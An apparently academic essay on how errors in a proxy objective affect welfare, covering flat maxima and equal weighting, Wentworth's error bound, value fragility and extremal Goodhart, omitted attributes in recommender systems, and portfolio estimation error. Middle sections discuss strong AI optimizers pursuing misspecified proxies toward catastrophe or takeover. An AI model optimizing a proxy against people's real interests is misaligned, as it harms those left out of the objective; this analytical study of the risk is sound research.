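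The argument that flat directions are harmless also has to assume that the slope error g is smaller where the curvature λ is smaller. If g shrinks in proportion to √λ, the loss is the same in every direction, and if it shrinks faster, the loss is smallest in the flattest directions. Flatness doesn't imply this assumption, but it may hold for near substitutes, since someone who misjudges one of two almost identical stocks will probably misjudge the other in the same way.

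The psychologist Gary McClelland raised a version of this problem soon after equal weighting became popular, in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (1978). He accepts the statistical results but denies that they apply to decisions. A prediction formula has to do well across all cases, whereas a decision maker wants only the best option and can ignore any option that is worse than another in every respect. Each remaining option is better than its rivals in one respect and worse in another, so the attributes are negatively correlated, which is the situation Dawes had excluded.

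McClelland models such options as points on a curve x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1, where x₁ and x₂ are an option's scores on two attributes. If a is large, one option does well on both. If a is close to 1, the curve is almost a straight line, and a gain on one attribute requires a nearly equal loss on the other. Suppose the true weights are 0.4 and 0.6 but the decision maker uses 0.5 for both. With a = 8, the best option scores about 0.89 and 0.94, but she picks one that scores 0.92 on both and loses 0.3% of the available utility. With a = 1.1, the objective has little curvature along most of the line. The best option scores 0.02 and 0.99, but she picks one that scores 0.53 on both and loses 11%. The same error in the weights causes a loss about 40 times as large when the curve is nearly straight.

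His real examples also show substantial losses. The Automobile Club of Southern California had weighted 11 attributes of cars, and another researcher applied its weights to 24 models. The best car scored 68, while the car that ranked first under equal weights scored 59 on the club's scale, a loss of 13%.

Dawes and McClelland both discuss how the Denver police chose a new type of bullet. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh stopping power against the risk of injury, so two researchers suggested weighting the criteria equally. Dawes considers this a success because the resulting bullet was better than the old one on both criteria and the city council accepted it. McClelland calculates that if the correct weight on stopping power had been 0.7, equal weights would have delivered only 65% of the utility of the best bullet available. Both can be right, since a bullet can be better than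 the old one and still be far from the best available.

Losses are usually small if the decision maker ranks the attributes correctly, so McClelland does not conclude that weights must be precise. With a = 2 and a true weight of 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 yields at least 95% of the available utility. Reversing the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 loses 40%. In the car example, weights based only on the ranking of the attributes selected the best car.

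### When the change in behavior matters

A large shift in behavior can do harm that a particular objective doesn't capture, even if the defenders are right that the shift barely affects welfare as measured by that objective.

Changing course is often expensive in itself. The Canadian trade publication Advisor.ca gives an example in which an optimizer chooses a portfolio with a standard deviation of 12.5%. The optimizer puts 45% of the money into Canadian stocks if the investor overestimates their expected return by half a percentage point, and 2% if the investor underestimates it by the same amount. Half a point is a tiny error for stock returns. Even with data from 1927 to 2010, the article reports, the 95% confidence interval for the US equity premium, the extra return on stocks over safe assets, runs from about 3.5% to 12.1%.

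If the correct weight is about halfway between the two, each mistake shifts it by about 21 percentage points. The loss is half the error times the shift, or roughly 0.05 percentage points of return a year, which few investors would notice. But if the estimate flips from one side to the other, the investor has to sell 43% of the portfolio and buy something else. If each sale or purchase costs 0.1% of the amount traded, he pays about 0.09% of his wealth, more than he would lose by holding the wrong portfolio for a year. In 1991, Best and Grauer also found drastic changes in holdings with hardly any change in a portfolio's return or risk.

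Flat objectives also make behavior hard to predict. Winterfeldt and Edwards describe payoffs as instructions to the volunteer, and call them feeble because they hardly punish someone who doesn't follow them. An experimenter who knows the payoffs exactly still can't tell which cutoff a sensible volunteer will use. An optimizer follows even feeble instructions exactly, so a small error in them can change its behavior a lot. Suppose an update to the budgeting app changes the slope error in the flat direction from 0.1 to −0.1. The household's spending on takeaway rises from about $50 to about $191 a month. The household loses the same half point of welfare under both versions, but a takeaway owner who planned around its earlier orders would have been badly wrong.

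The household's objective also omits the owner's income. The effect of an error on such interests must be calculated differently, because x* is a peak for the household but generally not for anyone else. Let V(x) be the omitted interest and v its slope at x* in a flat direction. A slope error g then changes V by about vg/λ, which is proportional to the displacement. The household's own loss in that direction is small because the slopes of U are zero at its peak. Under the original app, the takeaway owner loses $70 of the household's monthly $120, or 58%.

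Akerlof and Yellen built a theory of recessions on this difference. In *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle, with Wage and Price Inertia* (1985), some firms leave their prices and wages unchanged after a change in the money supply. Each of these firms was close to its most profitable price before the shock, so its loss is proportional to the square of the shock, while the effect on total employment is proportional to the shock. Halving the shock cuts a firm's loss to a quarter but only halves the effect on employment, so for small shocks the firms' losses are negligible next to the harm to workers. Employment in the model is already too low, so even a small further fall does harm in proportion to its size.

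The research on equal weights contains a similar warning about omissions. Dawes reports a formula that predicts how happy a couple is from how often they make love minus how often they argue. In a sample of 27 people at the University of Oregon, this difference correlated 0.40 with self-rated happiness, although neither variable was statistically significant by itself. Dawes's explanation for why a model with arbitrary weights works, as Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, was that people are good at picking the relevant variables and bad at combining them. A flat maximum protects against errors in combining the variables, but not against leaving out a relevant one.

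A defender can reply that a complete welfare function would include the takeaway owner and the workers, so a direction that matters to them would not be flat. This is correct for omitted interests, and a direction may look flat in a measured objective only because the measurement left those interests out. Switching costs and unpredictability are harder to include because they depend on how one choice differs from the last or from what others expected, which no function of a single choice x can represent.

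## The case that only large errors somewhere in the objective matter

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a proxy can do serious damage only if it is badly wrong somewhere. His argument is based on the size of the error, whereas the amplification argument is based on the error's slope at the true optimum. If the proxy is within ε of the true objective at every available choice, maximizing the proxy loses at most 2ε of welfare, regardless of the curvature or the number of dimensions.

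In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) uses the term "value fragility" for the claim that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. The argument is a response to this worry.

### Two bounds

Suppose the value error e(x) lies between −ε and ε for every x in the action set, the set of choices open to the optimizer. The chosen point x̂ maximizes the proxy, so U(x̂) + e(x̂) is at least U(x*) + e(x*). Rearranging gives

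U(x*) − U(x̂) ≤ e(x̂) − e(x*) ≤ 2ε

The loss is largest when a proxy underrates the best choice by ε and overrates the chosen one by ε. Suppose one budget is worth 10 and another 9.81, and the proxy underrates the first by 0.1 and overrates the second by 0.1. Their scores are then 9.90 and 9.91, so the household picks the second and loses 0.19, just under the limit of 2ε, or 0.2.

This proof uses no slopes or second derivatives, so it covers objectives with kinks, choices from a list, binding limits and directions with no curvature, where the shift formula fails. Only the difference between the errors at two points matters, so a constant error does no harm, however large. If the optimizer stops early, with a proxy score τ below the maximum, the loss is at most 2ε + τ.

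In a quadratic objective, the limit on welfare also limits behavior. A shift δ along an eigenvector with curvature λ costs ½λδ², and this can't exceed 2ε, so

|δ| ≤ 2√(ε/λ)

Losses along different eigenvectors add up, so the bound holds for each of them separately. With ε = 0.001, the household's choice can move by at most 0.063 units in the stiff direction and 0.63 in the flat one. For the random objective with a thousand choices, λ was about 2 × 10⁻⁷ in the flattest direction, so the choice could move by up to 141 units. A tiny value error can still cause a large change of behavior in flat directions, but the welfare loss stays below 0.002. That limit doesn't apply to the takeaway owner, because the effect on him grows with the shift.

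### Small slopes and small values

The budgeting app's slope error of 0.1 moved the household by 10 units and reduced its welfare by 0.5. This is consistent with Wentworth's bound, because an error with a small slope can become large in value. Over 10 units, a constant slope of 0.1 adds up to a value error of 1.0, which is twice the loss.

The table compares three errors along the flat direction. Each has a slope of 0.1 at the true optimum, so the shift formula predicts a shift of 10 for all three.

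| Error | Largest value error ε | Actual shift | Limit on shift, 2√(ε/λ) | Actual loss | Limit on loss, 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant slope | 1.0 (at the chosen point) | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Same slope, levels off at ±0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 6.3 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Ripple, 0.001 × sin(100δ) | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.63 | 0.000001 | 0.002 |

The ripple is as steep as the straight line at first, but it peaks after 0.016 units and the app stops there. The shift formula assumes a nearly constant slope, so it does not apply here. An error of the same height but a different shape could shift the app's choice further, but by at most 0.63 units, which would move about $4.50 a month from takeaway to restaurants.

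The right description depends on how the mistake arose. If an app overrates every additional restaurant meal, its error keeps growing as the household spends more. When the app instead adds a little noise to its rating of each budget, the error is more like a ripple, varying slightly from budget to budget.

High dimension can also make ε larger. Suppose welfare is the sum of a thousand separate items and the proxy misjudges each by at most 0.001. If all the errors have the same sign, the total error can reach 1, and an optimizer that controls every item separately will favor choices where the errors add up in the proxy's favor. In that case ε is 1, and the bound is 2 instead of 0.002. Keeping ε fixed as the number of items grows requires estimating each item more precisely.

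### Whether a proxy can be close everywhere

People who think values are fragile can accept the proof and reject its premise. Designers fit a proxy to familiar cases, but a strong optimizer searches unfamiliar ones. Wentworth agrees that the danger lies in those unfamiliar cases. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and he describes such failures as problems of generalization, not approximation. One of his examples is a British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. The number of dead snakes tracked the number removed from the wild reasonably well before the farms appeared, but not at all afterward.

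Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the idea of value fragility in 2009. He argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality in detail. Most of his examples remove a single value. People who never got bored might replay one perfect experience forever, and people with no desire for contact with reality might spend their lives in machines that simulate happiness. A proxy missing one of these values could still score almost every option in ordinary life correctly, because the options it misjudges don't exist yet. He also suggested that small random changes to an exact specification of worthwhile happiness would quickly destroy the value of the result.

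In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) looks for a formal argument behind these examples. The closest he finds is called "extremal Goodhart". A proxy utility function may be correlated with the true one across the limited range of options people normally consider. Extreme optimization searches a much larger space, in which the correlation breaks down. If it breaks down completely, a maximal proxy score gives no information about true value, so the expected result is no better than a random point in that space. Someone who sees no worth in a random arrangement of matter should then expect to lose almost everything.

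Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it lacks an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down. He also points out that it applies to differences between people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Taken at face value, the argument implies that almost anyone's ideal future is worthless to almost everyone else. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than that, and that learning why could show how far the argument applies to AI systems.

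Cross and colleagues make the problem of unfamiliar cases precise. Besides the finite world of the railway switches, they study a world described by n continuous variables, each between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the proxy is within a tolerance α of people's values except on a small share β of states. They prove that however small α and β are, some proxy meets this condition and still leads a strong enough optimizer to the worst possible state. The proxy they construct matches the true objective almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the state people value least.

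Random testing is unlikely to find such a spike. If the spike covers one state in a billion, a tester needs about three billion random samples for a 95% chance of hitting it once, whereas an optimizer moves directly toward it. The spike doesn't have to be narrow when there are many variables. A region that spans half the range of each of 100 variables contains only about one state in 10³⁰. High dimension is therefore a danger even if the true objective is perfectly conditioned, because a proxy can agree with it on nearly all states and still be wrong over a wide region.

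*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a companion post to the paper, concedes that a proxy within ε of people's values everywhere would rule out the worst outcomes. It argues that nobody can feasibly guarantee such a close match, because changing either function in one small region can drastically alter the largest gap between them.

These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues call their spike unnatural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To calculate the probability of catastrophe, they would need a prior distribution over proxies. One obvious prior favors simple functions, but the choice of universal computer used to define simplicity can make that probability arbitrarily large or small. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives only a very wide range, and states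 the belief that non-trivial fractions of the approximations likely to end up in AI systems would be catastrophic and good, respectively.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that errors in approximation, estimation and optimization always make trained models deviate from their intended objective, however well people specify it. By Wentworth's bound, these deviations can cause harm only if they are large at a choice the optimizer can reach. Even large errors can be harmless if extreme errors are rarer than extreme true values, as a contributor to *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* notes.

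A designer who wants a proxy to be close everywhere also has to convey enough information about what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study how much information is enough. A robot with random, untrained controls falls over and does little harm, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective rearranges the world to suit that objective. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable optimizer of almost any fixed objective about outcomes ends in catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits about the true objective. Limiting the optimizer's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

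The number of bits needed to specify a safe objective depends on how much structure human values have. Thirty yes-or-no features describe about a billion possible outcomes. If the value of each outcome is unrelated to the others, the designer has to supply information about all billion. If value is a weighted sum of the features, thirty weights determine the value of every outcome, including combinations nobody has seen. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that a weighted sum is too simple, since happiness that nobody consciously experiences would be worth nothing to him. But values can depend on interactions between features, such as happiness and consciousness, and still have far more structure than a list of unrelated numbers. The case for fragility weakens as a proxy captures more of that structure.

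### When the proxy omits something people care about

A flat direction in welfare becomes dangerous when the proxy slopes along it. Danger can also arise when the proxy is flat and welfare is steep. This happens whenever the proxy leaves something out, because the error in its slope is then the entire slope of the missing part.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. Limited resources force trade-offs between them, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The proxy counts only some of the attributes. If the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor, because otherwise the optimizer could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts.

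The main example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. In the best state, each is 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. These start at 2 each, while diversity and well-being start at 6 each and can't fall below zero.

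| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Best point on the way | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimizer helps, because revenue and engagement are low. After the best point, each further gain in the proxy lowers the true total, which ends lower than it started. The general bound still applies. The proxy leaves out 10 points of value at the best state and none at the end, so the loss can't exceed 10. The actual loss is 5.9.

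The floor of zero keeps this loss finite. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the loss has no limit. With the floors ignored, the states that resources allow and that give at least a chosen level of welfare must form a closed and bounded set, whatever the level. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, optimizing any such incomplete proxy eventually pushes welfare below any given level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. They show that the condition is also necessary.

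Diminishing returns can satisfy the condition. It is met if attributes contribute separately to welfare and to resource use, each extra unit uses at least some minimum of resources, and the welfare gained per unit of resources falls steadily to zero as an attribute increases. For example, suppose two attributes x and y share 10 units of resources, welfare is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, and the proxy counts only x. Welfare is −0.01 at x = y = 5, −1 at x = 10 and y = 0, and about −22,000 at x = 20 and y = −10. The proxy rises at each step, although the increase in x from 10 to 20 adds almost nothing to welfare.

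The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks this condition misses what goes wrong. He considers happiness x and beauty y, with welfare x + y, floors of zero and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Welfare falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 if it started at (2, 2). The theorem's condition holds in both cases, so it can't by itself predict whether people end up worse off than they started. It also excludes every welfare function with a lowest possible value, even though a proxy can do great harm in those cases too. Neth instead starts from the idea that the best feasible states don't have every omitted attribute at its floor. In that case the proxy's final state can't be the best one, whether or not the loss is unlimited.

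Listing every attribute doesn't remove the problem. Cross and colleagues examine proxies that increase with everything people value but make different trade-offs. For example, an AI system that runs a restaurant, and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, could sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They prove that the worst such proxy leads to the state people like least on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can be raised without lowering another. This limits the damage somewhat, because the system won't waste resources that could improve both attributes. A proxy can reach the worst state of all only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape. The theorem allows trade-offs of any kind, so the proxies behind these outcomes can have very large value errors. If the proxy is within ε of the true objective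 across the possible states, the loss is still at most 2ε.

The first of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in a correctly weighted proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do when nobody has a list of what the proxy omits, and it can backfire in a changing world. For example, a system required to hold a tree's height constant would have to keep cutting the tree as it grew.

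The second remedy is to update the proxy as conditions change. At each step, the designer includes the attributes that add the most welfare per unit of resources. Small steps then improve welfare, as long as the optimizer doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to react. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to include until all four reach 5, and the designer should stop the optimizer there. But to recognize that point, the designer has to know how much diversity and well-being are worth, which the proxy left out.

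## Which directions the errors fall in

The amplification argument is based on a slope error of about the same size in every direction, while the examples of flat maxima are based on a shift of about the same size in every direction. Statistical theory supports an intermediate assumption, that the slope error is proportional to √λ, in which case the condition number has no effect on the loss.

### Three patterns of error

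The table shows each assumption applied to an objective with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, like the household's. In each pair, the first number is for the stiff direction and the second is for the flat one.

| Assumption | Slope errors | Shifts | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shifts | 1 and 0.01 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.005 |
| Equal slope errors | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 10 | 0.005 and 0.5 |
| Slope errors proportional to √λ | 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.1 and 1 | 0.005 and 0.005 |

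With equal shifts, 99% of the loss comes from the stiff direction. With equal slope errors, 99% comes from the flat one.

In a large problem, the choice of assumption can greatly change the welfare loss. The square random objective with a thousand choices had an average curvature of 1 and a smallest curvature of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. If every slope error is 0.001, the loss in the flattest direction alone is 2.5 units. If instead every shift is 0.001, or every slope error is 0.001 × √λ, the total loss across all thousand directions is 0.0005 units.

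Each pattern has a plausible source. Equal shifts arise when someone knows the shape of the objective but puts its peak in the wrong place, such as by copying the household's ideal budget from a smudged note. The slope error is then Hδ, which is small in flat directions. Equal slope errors arise when someone judges the value of each item separately, with about the same error for each. Omitted interests can be just as damaging, because the value of takeaway orders to the restaurant's owner is unrelated to the curvature of the household's welfare. The √λ pattern arises when someone learns the objective from data.

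### Objectives learned from data

A statistical model assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. In the terms used so far, the choice x is the list of d parameters. The true objective is the average log-probability the model assigns to new cases, and the proxy is the same average over the n cases in the sample.

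Suppose someone predicts a number as a weighted sum of two inputs. The first input is +1 or −1, the second is +0.1 or −0.1, and the outcome also contains normal noise with variance 1. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of an outcome is minus half the squared prediction error. Its curvature in each weight is the average squared input, which is 1 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. The slope error from a single case is the noise times the input, so its variance is also 1 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. Averaging over 100 cases divides these variances by 100, leaving typical slope errors of 0.1 and 0.01, as in the last row of the table.

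The estimate of the second weight is typically off by 1, ten times as much as the estimate of the first, because the second input barely varies and so the data contain little information about its weight. The small variation also means that an error in this weight hardly affects the predictions.

The match between noise and curvature holds for any correctly specified model, meaning one that contains the true distribution, under standard smoothness conditions. Statisticians call it Bartlett's second identity, and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) uses it to derive the accuracy of maximum likelihood. Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, and differentiating that sum twice gives an equation between the variance of the slope and the average curvature. The slope error from n cases therefore has covariance H/n, and the expected loss is

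½ tr(H⁻¹ · H/n) = d/(2n)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the example this is 2/200 = 0.01. The number of parameters matters, but the condition number has dropped out.

Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, give d/(2n) as the average loss in the large-sample limit and note that no other method can improve on it when the model is correctly specified. In this limit, 2n times the loss follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. With two parameters and 100 cases, one sample in twenty gives a loss above 0.03, three times the average. With a thousand parameters, the loss rarely differs from its average by more than about 10%.

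So high dimension does harm here, but much less than the amplification argument suggests. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the data needed to keep the loss the same, whether or not the new parameters create flat directions.

The sample size needed for the formula to apply depends on the model. In *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) study a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes with normally distributed inputs. The loss is of order d/n once n exceeds a constant times B × d, where B measures how strongly the inputs determine the outcome. With much less data, some weighted sum of the inputs probably separates the yeses from the noes perfectly. The likelihood then keeps rising as the weights grow, so the proxy has no peak.

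Models of counts, such as the number of accidents at a junction, can need far more data than logistic regression. Lerasle and Roche (2026), in *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model*, find that the required sample size is of order e^(B²) × d. At B = 3, the factor multiplying d is about 8,100, compared with 3 in logistic regression. Over a range of sample sizes between d and this threshold, the estimate exists but is less accurate than d/n implies. Much of this model's curvature comes from rare cases with very high expected counts, and a small sample may not contain any.

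### When noise and curvature don't match

The cancellation depends on a correct model. The expected loss in large samples is tr(H⁻¹G)/(2n), where G is the covariance of the slope from a single case, and only a correct model guarantees that G equals H. If the unpredictable noise in the two-input example had variance 4 instead of the 1 assumed in the model, G would be 4H and the expected loss would quadruple.

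The mismatch can also be worse in some directions than in others. Mourtada and Gaïffas call tr(H⁻¹G) the effective dimension. With curvatures of 1 and 0.01, it is 2 if the model is correct. If the slope noise instead has variance 1 in both directions, the effective dimension is 1 + 100 = 101. With 100 cases, the loss is then 0.505, the same as the household's loss under equal slope errors. Mourtada and Gaïffas note that the effective dimension can be arbitrarily large, and that methods that stay within the model, including penalized maximum likelihood, typically have the same problem.

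This formula measures the loss relative to the best parameters the wrong model allows. If the model leaves out something that matters, the omission adds a further loss that more data of the same kind doesn't reduce.

Even a correct model can do badly if people use it in situations unlike those that produced the data. Suppose the second input varies by ±0.1 in the data but by ±1 when people use the model. The estimate of its weight is typically off by 1, and that error adds 0.5 to the loss instead of 0.005. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that the loss in use scales with tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where I_S is the curvature under the data and I_T the curvature in use. Here the trace is 101 instead of 2. They also prove that, for correctly specified models, no other method using the same data does better by more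 than a constant factor, so the larger loss is due to the data rather than the method.

A direction is therefore dangerous if changing the objective along it barely affects the fit to the data but greatly affects the results when the objective is used. The same can happen with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons how to score an AI system's outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that the comparisons don't determine the scores outside the cases they cover.

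The √λ pattern would be a reasonable guess if the app learned from the household's own spending. If a household hardly cares how it splits its meals between restaurants and takeaway, its spending reveals little about its preference between them, and it loses little if the app gets that preference wrong. The guess would be much worse for an app that learned from other households, some of which can't eat restaurant food for medical reasons.

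### What counts as a large deviation

The condition number of the household's objective fell from 100 to 1 when hundreds of dollars replaced tens in the flat direction. Such a change of units is always possible. Let x = Sy, where y is the same choice in new units and S is any invertible matrix. The slope error becomes Sᵀg and the curvature becomes SᵀHS, so the loss is half of

(Sᵀg)ᵀ(SᵀHS)⁻¹(Sᵀg) = gᵀH⁻¹g

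and stays the same. Setting S = H^(−½) makes the curvature 1 in every direction, so any objective with a proper peak is perfectly conditioned in suitable units.

Changing the units doesn't remove the problem, because it changes the errors too. Slope errors that were equal in the household's flat and stiff directions become ten times as large in the flat direction as in the stiff one, and shifts that were equal become a tenth as large there. Slope errors proportional to √λ become equal in every direction. The claim that an objective is ill-conditioned can therefore be restated as a claim that the errors are concentrated in certain directions, and the restated claim is the one that needs evidence.

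The size of a shift also depends on units. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, describe two stocks that each have an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The best fully invested portfolio of the two stocks puts half in each. An investor who thinks the first stock will return 9% puts 635% of his wealth into it and −535% into the second.

This shift is huge as a share of wealth. But if 8% is the return above cash, the mistaken portfolio has a volatility of 26% instead of 20%, and a Sharpe ratio of 0.31 instead of 0.40. That is a serious loss, but far smaller than one might expect from gross positions of nearly twelve times the investor's wealth, because the two positions nearly cancel.

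Anyone who calls a deviation large should therefore say by what measure. A broker who charges by the amount traded cares about gross positions, and the takeaway owner cares about dollars spent on takeaway. The investor's measure is δᵀHδ, which is twice the loss and doesn't depend on units.

### Portfolios estimated from past returns

An investor who estimates expected returns by averaging past ones produces errors with the √λ pattern. With A for risk aversion and Σ for the covariance matrix of monthly returns, the curvature of the investor's objective is H = AΣ. The average of T independent months has an error with covariance Σ/T, which is proportional to H. For N assets and a known Σ, the expected loss is therefore

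½ tr((AΣ)⁻¹ · Σ/T) = N/(2AT)

which is a result of Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*. With 25 assets, 120 months of data and A = 3, it comes to 25/720, or about 0.035. The investor loses the equivalent of 3.5 percentage points of certain return every month.

Correlation between the assets doesn't appear in this formula. When the investor with two stocks overestimated the return on one of them by a percentage point, a correlation of 0.95 made the resulting loss about ten times as large. But an error in one stock alone becomes less likely as the correlation rises, because the two average returns tend to be too high or too low together when they come from the same months of data. With five years of returns and a volatility of 20%, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 12.6 percentage points if the stocks are uncorrelated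 and 2.8 if their correlation is 0.95. The smaller errors exactly offset the greater sensitivity. They wouldn't if the forecasts came from analysts who judge each company separately, so the dispute between Michaud and Kritzman depends partly on how investors get their estimates.

Higher correlation between the assets makes the estimated weights less stable, even when the expected loss stays the same. *Theoretical and empirical estimates of mean-variance portfolio sensitivity* (Palczewski and Palczewski, 2014) shows that errors in the average returns add about tr(Σ⁻¹)/(A²T) to the expected squared distance between the estimated and the best weights. The trace is the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of Σ, so the smallest eigenvalues contribute the most. Suppose the 25 assets each have a monthly volatility of 6%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, a typical weight is off by 70% of the investor's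 wealth. At a correlation of 0.95, it is off by 222%. The expected loss is 3.5 percentage points a month in both cases.

Even without amplification by flat directions, the estimation errors in many small problems can add up to a loss larger than the whole gain from investing. With perfect knowledge, the investor would gain θ²/(2A) over holding cash, where θ is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio. In Kan and Zhou's example with 25 assets, θ is 0.3 and the gain is 1.5 percentage points a month, less than half the expected loss from estimation. The investor does better in cash unless θ² exceeds N/T, which here requires a monthly Sharpe ratio above 0.46.

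### Estimating the covariance matrix too

In practice the investor also has to estimate Σ, so the proxy has the wrong curvature as well as the wrong slope. Kan and Zhou derive the exact expected loss for normally distributed returns. The part that comes from errors in expected returns is N/(2AT) multiplied by

T²(T − 2) / ((T − N − 1)(T − N − 2)(T − N − 4))

which grows without limit as N approaches T − 4. For large N and T it is close to 1/(1 − N/T)³, the factor that the Marchenko-Pastur law gave for an investor who trusted an estimated covariance matrix. The table gives the results for 120 months of data and A = 3, in percentage points of certain return a month.

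| Assets N | Loss with Σ known | Factor for estimating Σ | Loss with Σ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 7.4 |
| 60 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 74 |

Even if the investor knew the expected returns exactly, errors in the covariance matrix would lose him 14% of the possible gain with 10 assets and 56% with 25. With 60 assets, he would lose more than the entire gain and do worse than if he held cash. One reason is that the estimated inverse of Σ is too large on average, by a factor of T/(T − N − 2). With 25 assets, this makes his positions 29% too big on average.

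Lopez de Prado blamed the instability of optimized portfolios on the high condition numbers that correlated assets produce. For an unconstrained investor with normally distributed returns, Kan and Zhou's formula implies that correlation can't be the reason for the loss of utility. The true covariance matrix enters the formula only through θ, so two markets with the same θ give the same expected loss however different their condition numbers are. Correlation does make the weights erratic, which matters if trading is expensive. The loss depends on the number of assets per month of data.

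Kan and Zhou argue, against many earlier researchers, that errors in the covariances are negligible next to errors in expected returns only when N/T is small, because the two kinds of error multiply. In eight sets of stocks and bonds with 5 to 17 assets, Palczewski and Palczewski find that errors in the covariance matrix typically account for 28% of the instability of the weights with monthly data and 14% with weekly data. More frequent data improve the estimate of the covariances but barely improve the estimate of average returns, whose error depends almost entirely on how many years the data cover.

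### Equal weights as a benchmark

An investor who splits his money equally among N assets estimates nothing, so he has no estimation error. He loses only the extra return that a better mix would have earned. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested whether optimizers could beat this equal split. They compared 14 methods on seven sets of monthly returns, including US industries and national stock indexes. Most of the methods had been designed to reduce estimation error. Each month, a method chose a portfolio using the previous 120 months of data, and the researchers recorded its return over the next month.

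In the published version, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), they report that none of the 14 was consistently better than equal weights in Sharpe ratio, in certainty-equivalent return (the safe return that would be worth as much to the investor) or in the amount of trading it required. These were the monthly Sharpe ratios for two of the data sets in the 2006 draft:

| Data set | Best mix, chosen in hindsight | Equal weights | Basic optimizer on new data |
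|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| International indexes | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.07 |

The gap between the first two columns suggests that optimization could improve results a lot, although hindsight exaggerates the gap. The basic optimizer lost all of that potential gain and more. Its weights on US industries ranged from about −3.8 million percent to +970,000 percent. DeMiguel and colleagues divide each holding by the sum of all holdings so that the weights add up to 100 percent, which inflates the weights when the sum is close to zero.

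They also calculate how much data the basic optimizer would need to overtake equal weights. For US stocks, the answer is about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 months for 50, or 250 and 500 years. Most of this follows from the formula N/(2AT). If the best portfolio has a monthly Sharpe ratio of S and equal weights have one of s, an investor who puts the right total amount into the equally weighted portfolio loses (S² − s²)/(2A). The optimizer loses less only if

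T > N/(S² − s²)

With their values of S = 0.15 and s = 0.12, this gives about 3,090 months for 25 assets and 6,170 for 50, before counting any error in the covariances.

The result is very sensitive to the two Sharpe ratios. With S = 0.40 and s = 0.20, DeMiguel and colleagues' full condition, which includes errors in the covariances, requires only about 320 months for 25 assets. The requirement rises to more than 29,000 months in one of their simulated markets, where equal weights achieve 98% of the best Sharpe ratio. The 3,000-month figure therefore reflects how well equal weights perform in the US stock market as much as how badly optimizers perform.

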